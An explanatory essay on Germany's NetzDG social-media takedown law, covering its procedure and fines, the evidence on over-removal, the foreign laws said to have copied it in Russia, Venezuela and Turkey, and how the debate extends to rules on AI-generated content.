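# Germany's NetzDG takedown law, the laws abroad that followed it, and the argument about AI content rules

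## What the German law required and the warning drawn from it

The Network Enforcement Act (Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz, or NetzDG) is a 2017 German law that governed how large social networks handled complaints about illegal posts. Networks had 24 hours after a complaint to remove manifestly unlawful content, meaning posts that are obviously illegal without close examination. A company whose complaints system failed risked a fine of up to 50 million euros. The Act changed how quickly and by what procedure companies had to act on speech that was already illegal, without creating new speech crimes. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's regulation on online platforms, has largely replaced it. Critics still cite the NetzDG as a precedent for later laws in authoritarian states and for rules that democracies are now writing on AI-generated content.

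### Why Germany acted

In 2015 Germany took in large numbers of refugees, and hateful posts became a national political issue. Daniel Holznagel, a judge who had helped draft NetzDG at the Justice Ministry, thinks the refugee debate explains less than people suppose and puts more weight on the algorithms that selected what users saw (*The Free Speech Recession Hits Home*, 2023). At that time, the algorithms often rewarded provocative and aggressive posts because they kept people engaged. Users who reported criminal posts often got a frustrating answer or none. They could sue, but hardly anyone did, because a lawsuit over a single post was expensive and likely to bring little in damages.

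Networks already had a legal duty to act before the NetzDG. In Europe, the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 governed intermediary liability, the legal responsibility of a platform for what its users post. A platform is not liable for a user's illegal post until it learns of the post, and it must then remove the post promptly or lose that protection. Lawyers call this arrangement "notice and takedown", and the Bundesregierung (2020), Germany's federal government, described the NetzDG as building on it in its evaluation of the law. Under the directive, governments may not require platforms to search everything their users upload. The directive did not set a complaints procedure or a deadline in hours or days.

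Germany first tried a voluntary code. In 2015 the Justice Ministry set up a task force with social media companies and civil society groups. The companies promised to provide easy reporting tools, review most reported posts within 24 hours and delete those that broke German law. Jugendschutz.net, a youth protection agency, then tested them by filing complaints as ordinary users. In early 2017 YouTube deleted 90 percent of the criminal content the agency reported, Facebook 39 percent and Twitter 1 percent. Based on those figures, the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Draft Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017) called the voluntary measures inadequate. It also cited fake news during the 2016 US election campaign as a reason to act.

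The government's later evaluation found that when jugendschutz.net reported the same posts again under its own name, the companies removed nearly all of them. They could evidently recognise illegal content when an organisation reported it, which suggests that the problem was how they handled reports from ordinary users. The new law targeted roughly that problem. The ministry published its draft in March 2017, the governing parties introduced a bill in May, and the Bundestag, the German parliament, adopted an amended version on 30 June. The Act took effect on 1 October 2017, and the networks had until the start of 2018 to set up their procedures.

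### From complaint to removal

The Bundestag's *Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017) covered commercial platforms where people share content of any kind. It excluded news sites responsible for their own articles, private messaging services, and platforms devoted to one kind of content. Its main duties applied only to networks with at least two million registered users in Germany.

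The law treated a post as unlawful only if it met the description of one of about twenty offences in the existing Criminal Code and had no legal justification. The list included insult, defamation, incitement to hatred, threats, and using the symbols of banned organisations. The ministry's draft had also listed the offences of disparaging the federal president, the state and its constitutional bodies. Parliament removed those and added the violation of privacy through intimate pictures.

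In a hypothetical case, a baker in Leipzig posts a photograph of her shop, and a stranger comments that she is a filthy pig. She opens the network's reporting form, which the Act required to be easy to recognise and always available, and selects "insult". The network must look at the complaint at once and check the comment against the listed offences. A reviewer sees plain abuse with no context that might excuse it, so the comment is manifestly unlawful, and the network has 24 hours from the complaint to delete it or block access to it.

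Suppose instead that the man is a customer who, after a quarrel over a bill, wrote that only a pig would charge such prices. That may be an insult or harsh but lawful criticism, and the reviewer has to weigh the circumstances. The network generally has seven days to decide. If he wrote that she sells spoiled meat, the post's legality depends on whether the claim is false. The network may then ask for his side and take longer than seven days. It may also refer a hard case to a recognised self-regulation body within the seven days and accept that body's decision. Holznagel names one such body, the FSM, which Meta and Google finance.

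Whatever it decides, the network must promptly tell both the baker and the man, and give its reasons. If it deletes the comment, it must keep a copy as evidence for ten weeks. If it leaves the comment up, the baker can complain to the Federal Office of Justice, which is in charge of fines and has an online form for such complaints.

The bill of May 2017 was stricter than the final Act. It set a flat seven-day limit for everything that was not manifestly unlawful, which the Act softened. It would also have made networks find and remove every copy of an illegal post on their platforms, a requirement the Act dropped.

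Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months. It had to state how many complaints came in and for what reasons, how many led to removal and how quickly, who reviewed them and with what training, and which criteria the reviewers applied. The criteria mattered because every large network has its own rules on what users may post, called community standards, which often forbid more than the law does. The ministry expected the reports to show whether a company was deleting posts under German criminal law or under its own rules.

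### What the fines punished

The Bundestag adopted a list of eight finable offences. Six concern the report and the complaints system: a missing or faulty report, complaints procedure or reporting form; no monthly checks by management; uncorrected organisational faults; and no training for reviewers. The other two concern the contact persons whom every network had to name in Germany for courts and police. The maximum fine is five million euros for the first six offences and 500,000 euros for the other two. The 50 million figure comes from a general German statute on regulatory offences, which multiplies the maximum by ten when the offender is a company.

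The list of offences does not include leaving a single illegal post online. Such a lapse counts only as evidence that the network's procedure does not work, and the drafters changed their minds about how strong that evidence is. In March 2017 the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection wrote that a single missed deadline could amount to an offence, though the authority might choose not to pursue isolated cases. Two months later, the explanatory notes to the governing parties' bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017), stated that one breach would normally not be enough, and that a network with defensible grounds for thinking a post lawful would not reveal a systemic fault by leaving it up. The bill's stated reason was that networks would delete too much if they feared a fine for every mistake.

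The authority read the law the same way. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung am 15. Mai 2019 zum Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, its president, Friehe (2019), told parliament that networks could be fined for breaching their organisational duties, not over individual cases. His office examined each user's complaint, decided whether the post was illegal, and grouped the illegal posts into larger files to look for a pattern of failure. It then had five such files, all at an early stage.

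Before the authority could fine a network over posts it had left up, it had to ask a judge whether they were unlawful. The judge's decision bound the authority, and if a post was lawful, the proceedings over it had to stop. In the baker's case, the network would not have been fined for one wrong refusal to delete, but it could have been fined millions of euros for a standing instruction to its reviewers to ignore insults.

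Deleting a lawful post was not one of the eight offences. If the network had removed the customer's remark about prices, and the remark was lawful criticism, the authority could have fined the company for a system that failed to inform him or give reasons, but not for the deletion. His remedy was an ordinary lawsuit against the network, outside the Act. The ministry required networks to give reasons so that users could go to court quickly, and it wrote that nobody had to put up with the removal of legitimate comments.

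In *Gewährleistung der Meinungs- und Informationsfreiheit in sozialen Netzwerken*, the law professor Alexander Peukert (2018) called the Act one-sidedly geared to deletion and proposed a procedure for restoring lawful posts. The industry association eco welcomed the rule in the fining guidelines that isolated errors should bring no penalty, but considered it only a first step against over-removal, in which platforms delete lawful posts to avoid legal risk.

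The ministry defended the Act by arguing that it did not restrict speech any further, because general law already required companies to delete illegal posts and the NetzDG only required them to have a procedure for doing so. Much of the later dispute is about whether that is true, or whether adding a deadline and a large fine changes how the existing duty works. Under the Act's text, a network could be fined for systematically leaving illegal posts up but not for systematically taking lawful posts down.

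### Later changes and replacement

Parliament amended the law through two statutes whose main changes came in 2021. One, aimed at right-wing extremism and hate crime, required networks to report content to the police when they had acted on a complaint and found reasonable suspicion of a serious crime. The report had to include data identifying the user. The other, the Bundestag's *Draft Act amending the Network Enforcement Act* (2021), required networks to describe in their transparency reports any software they used to recognise content for removal. It also let users whose posts had been removed, and complainants whose complaints had been rejected, demand an internal review.

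The companies had not challenged the original Act in court, but Google and Meta sued over these additions, followed by TikTok and Twitter, and they largely won. According to Holznagel, the courts found that the additions conflicted with the EU's country-of-origin principle, under which an online service is regulated mainly by the member state where it has its seat. For most of these companies, that is Ireland. The rulings were preliminary, but an appeal court confirmed them in March 2023, and the police-reporting duty effectively went unused. Holznagel considers it highly likely that the same objection applies to the NetzDG as a whole.

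By then the DSA had overtaken it. The EU regulation adopted both of the contested ideas, reports to the police and internal appeals, and Holznagel regards the German provisions as their models. It requires platforms to handle complaints about illegal content in a timely and diligent way, but sets no general deadline like the German law's 24 hours or seven days. The German government announced in 2023 that it would repeal the NetzDG, and in May 2024 the statute that adapts German law to the DSA removed nearly all of it. What remains is chiefly the duty to name someone in Germany who can accept court papers. In April 2026 the Justice Ministry published a draft law with new duties for online services, which the law firm Hengeler Mueller's *Ministerial draft bill to combat digital violence published* describes as an attempt to close gaps in enforcement.

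### Three kinds of AI content rule

The laws that critics now compare with the NetzDG differ considerably. Some prohibit companies that build or offer AI systems from generating certain content, such as sexual images of children. Companies comply by training the model to refuse, or by screening users' requests and the model's outputs. This happens before anything is published, so no one has a post to complain about. A company whose filters are too broad refuses lawful requests, and the only trace may be a refusal on one person's screen.

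Labelling rules let the material stay online but require someone to disclose that it came from an AI system. The label may be a visible notice or a hidden mark in the file that software can read. Depending on the law, the duty falls on the maker of the tool, the person who posts the material or the platform that shows it.

Removal deadlines for synthetic media come closest to the German model. Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video made or altered with AI, including deepfakes, which imitate real people. These rules require a platform to remove certain synthetic media within a fixed number of hours after a complaint or an official order, or face a penalty. As in the baker's case, the reviewer asks whether a listed offence has occurred, but may also have to judge whether a video is artificial or whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

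### The warning

Justitia, a Danish think tank, made the best-known case against the NetzDG in two reports, "The Digital Berlin Wall" (2019) and its sequel "Act Two" (2020). Jacob Mchangama's project The Future of Free Speech, which began at Justitia and is now a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has continued the argument. The Justitia reports dealt with social networks, and the argument was extended to AI later, when governments began to legislate on what AI systems produce.

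The full warning consists of three claims. The first is that a law like the NetzDG leads platforms to delete lawful speech at home to avoid the risk of fines. The second is that authoritarian governments copy the German law's deadlines, fines and vocabulary but leave out its safeguards, such as the requirement that an independent court first find a post unlawful. The third is that democracies will repeat both mistakes with AI by writing content rules that suppress lawful material in their own countries and give other governments a model for censorship.

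## Whether the law made platforms delete lawful speech

### Why a network might delete too much

Critics argue that a network risks more by leaving up an illegal post than by deleting a lawful one. Suppose a reviewer cannot decide whether the customer's remark about the baker's prices is an insult. If she leaves it up and it is illegal, the mistake may count towards a fine, whereas wrongly deleting it loses the company only one comment among millions. Human Rights Watch made this argument in early 2018, weeks after the law took full effect, writing that short deadlines and steep fines left companies with "little incentive to err on the side of free expression". Even courts find it hard to judge such remarks, because the answer depends on context and culture as well as law.

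David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, had objected more broadly that the draft made private companies responsible for regulating what people may say. The German government responded by pointing to changes in the bill, such as more flexible deadlines and an outside body for hard cases. Human Rights Watch thought this response missed Kaye's main point.

The organisation also listed users who had already lost posts or accounts, including a leader of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), a satirical magazine and a political street artist. It acknowledged that some of these removals were made under the companies' own rules, not the NetzDG. Much of the later evidence also leaves it unclear whether posts were removed under the law or under company rules.

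In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, the economists Müller and Schwarz (2025) generalise the ministry's defence of the Act. They recommend that governments base moderation rules on existing law, because this avoids new restrictions on speech and answers the charge of censorship. This is a good answer to the claim that the NetzDG banned new opinions, but a weaker one to Human Rights Watch, which complained about who applies the law and under what pressure.

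### One fine in two and a half years

The pressure the companies felt depended partly on how likely a fine was. At first they had little basis for judging this, because the government issued its fining guidelines only on 22 March 2018, almost three months after the complaints procedures had to be running. According to the federal government, the Federal Office of Justice had opened 1,462 proceedings by 30 June 2020, 1,353 of them because a user reported that a network had left a post up. It had dropped 682 proceedings and imposed a single fine, which was against Facebook and not yet final. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) gives the amount as two million euros.

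The fine was for an incomplete transparency report. Facebook's users could report a post with the ordinary button beside it or look for a separate NetzDG form elsewhere on the site, but Facebook counted only complaints made through the form. The office held that many reports made with the button were also NetzDG complaints, because users could not easily tell that only the form led to a check against German criminal law.

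For the law's first two and a half years, the authority fined nobody for leaving illegal posts up. This weakens the critics' argument but doesn't refute it, because a company's lawyers plan for possible fines, and in 2018 they could not know how restrained the authority would be.

### What the networks reported

In September 2020 Justice Minister Christine Lambrecht sent parliament the federal government's evaluation of the law. The government had so far found no signs that networks were removing too much. Its main evidence was the networks' own transparency reports, in which they said they had removed or blocked only about a fifth of the posts that users complained about. The table gives the evaluation's figures for the three best-known networks.

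| Posts removed or blocked, out of posts reported | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2018 | 362 of 1,704 (21%) | 58,297 of 214,827 (27%) | 28,645 of 264,818 (11%) |
| July–December 2018 | 369 of 1,048 (35%) | 54,644 of 250,957 (22%) | 23,165 of 256,462 (9%) |
| January–June 2019 | 349 of 1,050 (33%) | 71,168 of 304,425 (23%) | 46,702 of 503,464 (9%) |
| July–December 2019 | 1,043 of 4,274 (24%) | 71,907 of 277,478 (26%) | 137,171 of 843,527 (16%) |

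Facebook's totals are tiny more because its complaint form was hidden than because of how its users behaved. The YouTube and Twitter columns are hard to reconcile with the fear that networks would delete whatever anyone reported. In the first half of 2019, YouTube rejected more than three quarters of complaints and Twitter more than nine tenths.

However, a rejection rate doesn't show whether the posts a platform removed were illegal. If one in ten of YouTube's 71,168 removals in the first half of 2019 had been a mistake, the company would have deleted about 7,100 lawful posts, and its row in the table would look the same. The rate also depends on what people choose to report. One network told the government's legal evaluator that 95 percent of the posts reported to it were manifestly unlawful, while another put the figure at 8.69 percent and so should reject most complaints.

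The removal totals are also hard to interpret because they mix illegal posts with lawful ones that broke a company rule. Most large networks first checked a reported post against their community standards and deleted it worldwide if it broke them. They checked only the remaining posts against the German offences, and blocked those they judged illegal in Germany alone. Only YouTube reported how many of its removals came at the first step.

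The government argued that deleting a lawful post under community standards is not automatically over-removal, since a company may set rules for its own platform and the courts can review them. A critic can reply that a company worried about German fines may tighten those rules, so that deletions caused by the law appear to result from the company's own policy. The reply is plausible, since one network had lawyers work the listed offences into its community standards and then no longer needed a second check for those offences. The dispute is therefore partly about what should count as over-removal, and *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, an uncommissioned legal study, set out to find workable criteria for it.

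For its conclusion, the government relied on a legal report, *Evaluation des NetzDG*, in which Eifert, von Landenberg-Roberg and colleagues (2020) found no evidence of systematic over-removal. The Justice Ministry paid for the report, though Eifert and colleagues describe it as independent. They drew on court rulings, legal scholarship, press coverage and questionnaires to networks, campaign groups, lawyers and prosecutors. They could detect a wrongful deletion this way if someone had protested about it, but they had no sample of deleted posts to check. The government conceded that the available data were not enough to judge the quality of the networks' decisions.

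There is some reason to question the quality of platforms' decisions. In the second half of 2019, Twitter counted 2,502 cases in which a post's legality depended on whether a claim was true or on other facts. It asked the author for their side in 137 of them. Eifert and colleagues suggested that lawmakers consider requiring platforms to do so whenever a post is not manifestly unlawful.

### Facebook's worldwide removals

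Removals after NetzDG complaints were a very small part of what Facebook took down. The company removed 349 items after such complaints in the first half of 2019, while it removed 4.1 million items worldwide as hate speech under its own standards in the first quarter alone. The worldwide number had been rising, but the rise alone does not show that the German law caused it.

The count is global, though, so it doesn't show how much, if at all, Germany contributed to the rise, and several other things were pushing it up. Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Microsoft had promised the European Commission in May 2016 to review reports of illegal content within 24 hours. Facebook was also adding reviewers, reaching about 10,000 worldwide by early 2018, and its software was finding more posts before any user reported them. A company that gets better at detecting hate speech will remove more of it even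 if its rules and its fear of fines stay the same. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) notes that the effects of removal are hard to study because platforms release only aggregate data.

### Deleted comments in three countries

Researchers can get around the companies' secrecy by recording comments as they appear and checking which ones later disappear. The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), the study that critics of the NetzDG now cite most readily, used this method. It covered ten large Facebook pages and ten large YouTube channels in each of Germany, France and Sweden, all belonging to news media, politicians or parties. For two weeks per country in June and July 2023, researchers collected the comments under recent posts every eight or ten minutes. Of the 1,276,731 comments collected,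 43,497 disappeared.

Lawyers from each country then assessed a random sample of 1,000 deleted comments per platform in Germany and France. In Sweden, they assessed all the deleted comments, just over 800 per platform. Native speakers sorted the lawful comments by type.

| | Comments that disappeared: Facebook | Comments that disappeared: YouTube | Lawful share of deleted comments: Facebook | Lawful share of deleted comments: YouTube |
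| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 0.58% | 11.46% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| France | 1.19% | 7.23% | 92.1% | 87.5% |
| Sweden | 0.46% | 4.07% | 94.6% | 94.6% |

The coders classed more than 80 percent of the deleted German comments as general expressions of opinion, with no insult, hatred or advertising. The Future of Free Speech suggested that the high figures for Germany could reflect the NetzDG, and that deleting too much may be a bigger problem than deleting too little.

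The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell who had deleted a comment. The platform might have removed it, or the staff running a newspaper's or politician's page, or the person who wrote it, after noticing a typing error. The researchers treat all three as one phenomenon, but only deletions by the platform could be a response to the threat of a fine.

This strongly affects how to interpret the 99.7 percent figure, because most comments on most pages are lawful. If 99 in every 100 comments are lawful, and people delete their own for reasons unrelated to the law, then about 99 percent of those deleted comments will be lawful too. The researchers also did not assess the comments that stayed up, so their comparison between deleting too much and too little lacks a measure of how much illegal speech the networks missed.

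The study also had no baseline. All the data come from 2023, more than five years after the law took effect, so nobody can say whether the German figures were lower in 2016. Comparing countries is a poor substitute. Several big Swedish outlets had closed their YouTube comments, which brought smaller and more partisan channels into the sample. In France, the police killing of a teenager, Nahel Merzouk, set off riots and furious arguments during the two weeks of data collection. The results by platform do not fit the NetzDG explanation either. Germany had the highest deletion rate on YouTube, but its rate on Facebook, which was subject to the same law, was half that of France.

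In a 2020 study from the same circle, Justitia and two partners used a similar method on five Danish media pages on Facebook. They found that 6.2 percent of comments disappeared and that 1.1 percent of the deleted ones were illegal. The illegal share was the same on German YouTube in 2023, but Denmark had no law like the NetzDG, which makes it harder still to attribute the German deletions to the law.

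The Future of Free Speech wrote that its figures did not definitively establish that the law had an effect. The American magazine Reason (2024) nevertheless presented them as findings about how the German law and the DSA had worked in practice. The researchers had finished collecting comments in July 2023, before the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms in late August.

### Online hate and attacks on refugees

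The economists Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz tried to measure the law's effect in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2024). They collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for refugee. Google software gave each tweet a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1, roughly the share of people who would find it rude or disrespectful. The economists compared users who had been posting the most toxic tweets with everyone else, before and after the law. If the NetzDG made Twitter stricter, those users' tweets should have changed more.

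Among users chosen for their high past toxicity scores, the toxicity of tweets fell by about 19 percent of the average score. Choosing users this way may exaggerate the drop, since extreme scores tend to move back towards the average anyway. The economists also ran the comparison for followers of the AfD's Twitter account, whom they had not chosen by score, and found a fall of about 5 percent. An earlier study by Andres and Slivko, which compared right-wing Twitter users in Germany and Austria, also suggested a fall.

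Jiménez Durán and colleagues studied the law's effects offline using records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents, mostly damage to refugee housing. They compared municipalities with many and few AfD followers on Facebook. After the law, incidents fell by 1 percent more where the number of followers per head was one standard deviation higher. The effect was about twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, while surveys showed no improvement in attitudes towards refugees. The economists infer that the law made it harder to organise attacks online. In a separate test, they compared Germany with a weighted mix of 21 other countries, which stood in for Germany without the law, and estimated that the NetzDG prevented roughly 250 hate crimes a year.

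This is the best evidence for the defenders, but the measured toxicity would also have fallen if Twitter had deleted a good deal of harsh but lawful comment. The NetzDG covered illegal posts, whereas the software scored rudeness. "I don't like refugees", which is lawful, scores 0.41, slightly above the average for the tweets in the study. The economists could also see only tweets that were still online when they collected them, so the fall in toxicity reflects both posts that Twitter removed and posts that people decided not to write.

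Some of their other results are evidence against a broad chilling effect on speech. The number of tweets about refugees did not drop, talk of censorship did not increase, and the networks covered by the law gained about 8 percent more users relative to other websites and other countries. In *Moderating Without Censuring*, an article for a wider audience, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán present the law as having reduced hate "without harming public debate". The paper itself, however, lists the possibility of undermining free speech among the effects still to be investigated and calls it harder to measure. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that there was no overall measure of how moderation distorts what people say online.

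### How strong the case for over-removal is

The evidence from Germany suggests that platforms did not delete posts wholesale on request. But reviewers may have deleted posts when in doubt, or companies may have tightened their own rules to stay clear of the law. They had an incentive to do so, and it probably led to the removal of at least some lawful posts. No study has yet estimated how many. Researchers would need samples of removed posts from before and after 2018, with a record of who removed each one and under which rule. The networks had that information but did not publish it.

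## Whether authoritarian governments copied the law

The evidence that other governments copied the NetzDG comes mainly from the two Justitia reports. *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019) listed 13 countries and the European Union. Ten months later, the second *Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2020) added 11 more countries and also counted Egypt, bringing the number of countries to 25. The list runs from one close imitation to rules that have little in common with the German law.

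### What counted as a match

The reports cover laws, bills and official statements country by country. For each measure, they list the deadline for removal, who could demand it, whether the measure was in force, and whether anyone had mentioned the NetzDG in proposing or debating it. A measure qualified if it was "broadly similar" to the German model of intermediary liability, with no minimum number of shared features. The 2020 report included countries that followed the template "whether by conscious policy or not".

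Some entries therefore contain little of the German procedure. Ethiopia's law gives platforms 24 hours to remove posts but sets no penalty for failing to do so. Egypt's law has no deadline, and Brazil's bill did not oblige companies to delete posts. Cambodia had begun work on its law in 2010, seven years before the Bundestag adopted the NetzDG, and Kenya's guidelines came into force on 1 July 2017, the day after the Bundestag's vote.

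The reports' tables and text give the following breakdown.

| Link to the German law | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Officials or documents referred to it (13) | 2019 report: Belarus, France, Honduras, Malaysia, Philippines, Russia, Singapore, United Kingdom, Venezuela. 2020 report: Austria, Brazil, Kyrgyzstan, Turkey |
| Indirect, through Singapore's law (2) | Cambodia, Nigeria |
| None documented (10) | Australia, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mali, Morocco, Pakistan, Vietnam |

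Austria is a doubtful case. Mchangama and Alkiviadou report in their table that nobody mentioned the NetzDG there, but in their conclusion they count Austria among the countries that did. The Austrian bill does not name the German law, but the government told the European Commission that it was drawing on German and French experience.

In September 2020, ten of the 25 entries on the list were still bills, drafts or, in Britain's case, a policy paper. The list also includes fewer authoritarian countries than its reputation suggests. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political and press freedom, classed nine of the 25 as "not free". Only five of those nine had referred to the German law: Belarus, Honduras, Russia, Turkey and Venezuela.

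Publicity and press coverage soon dropped these distinctions. The press release for the second report, The Future of Free Speech's *The Digital Berlin Wall*, describes all 25 countries as "copy-pasting" the NetzDG. A press article that the group reproduces on its website says more than a dozen countries "have copied this legislation" to suppress dissent.

### Copying, citing and resembling

A government can copy the German provisions into its own law, cite Germany to defend a law with quite different provisions, or pass a law that happens to look similar. Justitia's total of 25 includes all three, although only the first is "copy-pasting" and resemblance alone is not evidence of influence.

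Most of the 13 countries in the top row of the table cited Germany without copying much. Singapore's government listed the NetzDG among several foreign laws in a discussion paper, then passed an act that lets a minister order corrections and removals. Honduran legislators referred to both the German and the Venezuelan law. In Nigeria, critics said a senator had plagiarized his bill from Singapore's law rather than Germany's.

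Russia, Venezuela and Turkey matter most to the critics' case because all three are authoritarian and officials in each cited Germany. The table compares their measures with the NetzDG.

| Measure | Deadline | What triggers removal | What platforms must remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, 2017 | 24 hours if manifestly unlawful, otherwise generally seven days | A complaint | Posts that meet the description of about twenty criminal offences |
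| Russia, bill of July 2017 | 24 hours | A user's complaint | Incitement to hatred, war propaganda, defamation, "inaccurate information" and anything else illegal to spread |
| Russia, laws of March 2019 | On notice, or the site is blocked | Prosecutors, through the state regulator | "Unreliable" information that could cause harm; blatant disrespect for the state |
| Russia, law of December 2020 | Without delay | The network's own monitoring, or a complaint | The same, plus calls to join unauthorised protests and much else |
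| Venezuela, 2017 | Six hours | Publication | Hatred on political, social, religious and other grounds |
| Turkey, 2020 | 48 hours | A court order or a user's complaint | Violations of privacy and personal rights, obscenity, offences against Atatürk's memory and more |

### Russia

Two deputies of the ruling party, United Russia, introduced the 2017 bill twelve days after the Bundestag's vote. They wrote in an explanatory note that they were following Germany (The Moscow Times, 2017). *Russian lawmakers want to force social networks to delete all 'illegal content'*, an explainer by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, describes the provisions they took over. The bill covered networks with more than two million registered users and required a complaint form, removal within 24 hours and regular published reports on complaints. The maximum fines were five million rubles for individuals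 and 50 million for companies. The German law used the same numbers in euros, but 50 million rubles was worth only about $830,000.

So many matching details are hard to explain by coincidence. But the deputies left out the parts of the German law that protect speech. Their bill allowed no extra days for difficult cases and did not limit removals to a fixed list of offences. Meduza read it as requiring a network to delete a post on a user's complaint alone. Under such a rule, the baker in Leipzig could have had her customer's remark about prices removed within a day by calling it inaccurate. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders condemned the bill as a copy of the German law, and a post on the technology blog Techdirt, *Russia Does A 'Copy/Paste' Of Germany's New 'Hate Speech' Online Censorship Law* (2017), spread that description.

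The bill passed a first reading in April 2018, then stalled for more than two years. In March 2019 President Putin signed two other laws, one against false news and one against disrespect for the state. They use a procedure that requires no court approval and that Richter (2021), in *Regulation of social media in Russia*, traces to 2013: the prosecutor-general or a deputy identifies illegal material, and the state regulator, Roskomnadzor, demands its removal and can block the site. Mchangama and Fiss seem to have treated the bill and these laws as one, since their table shows Russia with a 24-hour rule in force that anyone could trigger by complaining, when in 2019 that rule existed only in the stalled bill.

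The Russian bill became law in December 2020, after both Justitia reports had appeared. A timeline in *Legislative restrictions of freedom of assembly at the end of 2020* (2020), by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, shows that one of the bill's original authors added a duty to block calls to unauthorised protests days before the final vote. By then the text had become very different from Germany's. It applies to networks with 500,000 daily users in Russia and requires them to search for banned material themselves. A network that is unsure about a post must hide it and ask Roskomnadzor. According to Richter's *New rules on social networks* (2021), a user who objects to a removal can complain to the network and then to Roskomnadzor. In Germany, the authority that wanted to fine a network over a post had to ask a judge whether the post was illegal.

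The new rules took effect on 1 February 2021, with company fines of up to four million rubles, or about $54,000, according to Global Voices' *New Russian law demands self-censorship from social media platforms* (2021). Repeat offenders could lose 5 to 20 percent of their annual revenue. The authorities were already accusing foreign networks of interfering in Russian affairs by leaving up calls to protest for the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia moves to force tech giants to set up local offices* (2021). In March Roskomnadzor slowed down Twitter across the country. Two months later, once Twitter had removed all but 563 of some 5,900 tweets, Roskomnadzor lifted the restriction on fixed connections but not on mobile phones. By June, Richter reports, Facebook and Instagram together had been fined 43 million rubles for failing to block prohibited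 material.

Russia has since concentrated on punishing individuals. In 2022 lawmakers introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "fake" news about the army. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Russia gearing up to prosecute internet users for searching extremist content* (2025) describes a bill to fine people for searching for "extremist" content, which passed its second reading in July 2025. Neither measure resembles the NetzDG, which regulated companies and had no penalties for users.

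### Venezuela and Turkey

Venezuela adopted its Law Against Hatred in November 2017. Networks must remove hateful posts within six hours of publication, a deadline that does not depend on a complaint or a court ruling. Before the vote, Elvis Amoroso, a vice-president of the assembly that passed the law, cited the German fines and 24-hour deadline and said that such sanctions had produced positive results. Germany had no results yet, because networks there had until January 2018 to set up their procedures.

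The law also threatens users with 10 to 20 years in prison for promoting hatred. Mchangama and Fiss report that by 2019 the authorities had jailed or detained several people, including teenagers and journalists, over online "hate", and that one newspaper had told its journalists not to post about politics without approval. The NetzDG offered no model for the penalties behind these arrests, and Mchangama and Fiss themselves write that the two laws have had very different consequences.

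Turkey appears only in the second report. Its parliament passed Law 7253 in July 2020, after allegedly insulting tweets about President Erdoğan's daughter and son-in-law. A government spokesperson said Germany had been "our starting point". Networks with more than a million daily users must appoint a representative in Turkey, store their users' data there and respond to court orders and complaints within 48 hours. A network that refuses to appoint a representative risks advertising bans, fines and a court order that cuts its bandwidth by up to 90 percent. The digital rights group EFF (2020) considered the bandwidth cut the most troubling penalty because it practically blocks access to the site.

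Two of these features were also in the NetzDG, which required a contact person in the country and applied only to networks above a size threshold. The NetzDG had no provision for slowing down a whole network. On paper, Turkey's deadline is twice as long as Germany's 24 hours and a judge is often involved, so Turkey doesn't fit well with the claim that imitators simply drop the safeguards. But the protection a judge gives depends on the judge's independence, which a comparison of the two legal texts alone could miss. In an interview in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Germany revisits influential internet law as amendment raises privacy implications* (2020), Matthias Kettemann, a German internet law scholar, also pointed out that Turkey's telecommunications authority can order removals.

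In 2021 Russia required large foreign internet companies to open local offices or face advertising bans and blocking. A memo by the consultancy Kesarev (2021) called the measure "largely inspired" by Turkey's law.

### What the German example added

Mchangama and Fiss concede that several of the countries already had draconian restrictions and could have tightened them without the NetzDG. Mchangama and Alkiviadou go further and write that it would be misleading to blame Germany for the laws of authoritarian states.

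Russia's record supports the concession. *The End of the Open Internet* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, dates the country's website blacklist to July 2012, five years before the German law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Putin Regime Will Never Tire of Imposing Internet Control* lists later steps, including a 2013 law on blocking sites that call for riots and a 2014 law requiring companies to keep Russians' data in Russia. The March 2019 laws added new kinds of banned speech to these existing controls, and Russia could have passed them even if Germany had done nothing.

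Until Russia's 2017 bill became law, internet providers and website hosts did most of the blocking, on instructions from officials or courts. The bill shifted this work to social networks, which is the central idea of the NetzDG. Russian lawmakers might have reached that idea by themselves, but the matching thresholds, deadlines and fines suggest that they took it from Germany.

There are rival explanations for Turkey's Law 7253. Turkey had blocked several hundred thousand websites before 2020, according to EFF. *The Transnational Diffusion of Digital Authoritarianism*, by Yilmaz, Mamouri and colleagues, traces the country's digital controls to earlier Turkish practice, the examples of China and Russia, and Western companies that helped such practices spread. AidData's *Innovators and Emulators* likewise treats Turkey as one of five countries that have learned censorship from China and Russia.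 These studies cover far more than social media laws, so they don't rule out a German contribution to the law, but they suggest it was small.

When Malaysia passed its Anti Fake News Act in April 2018, the communications minister said that Germany had "its own anti-fake news law". The NetzDG covers a false statement only if it amounts to one of the listed offences, such as defamation. Because the German law doesn't ban false news in general, the minister can hardly have taken Malaysia's ban from it.

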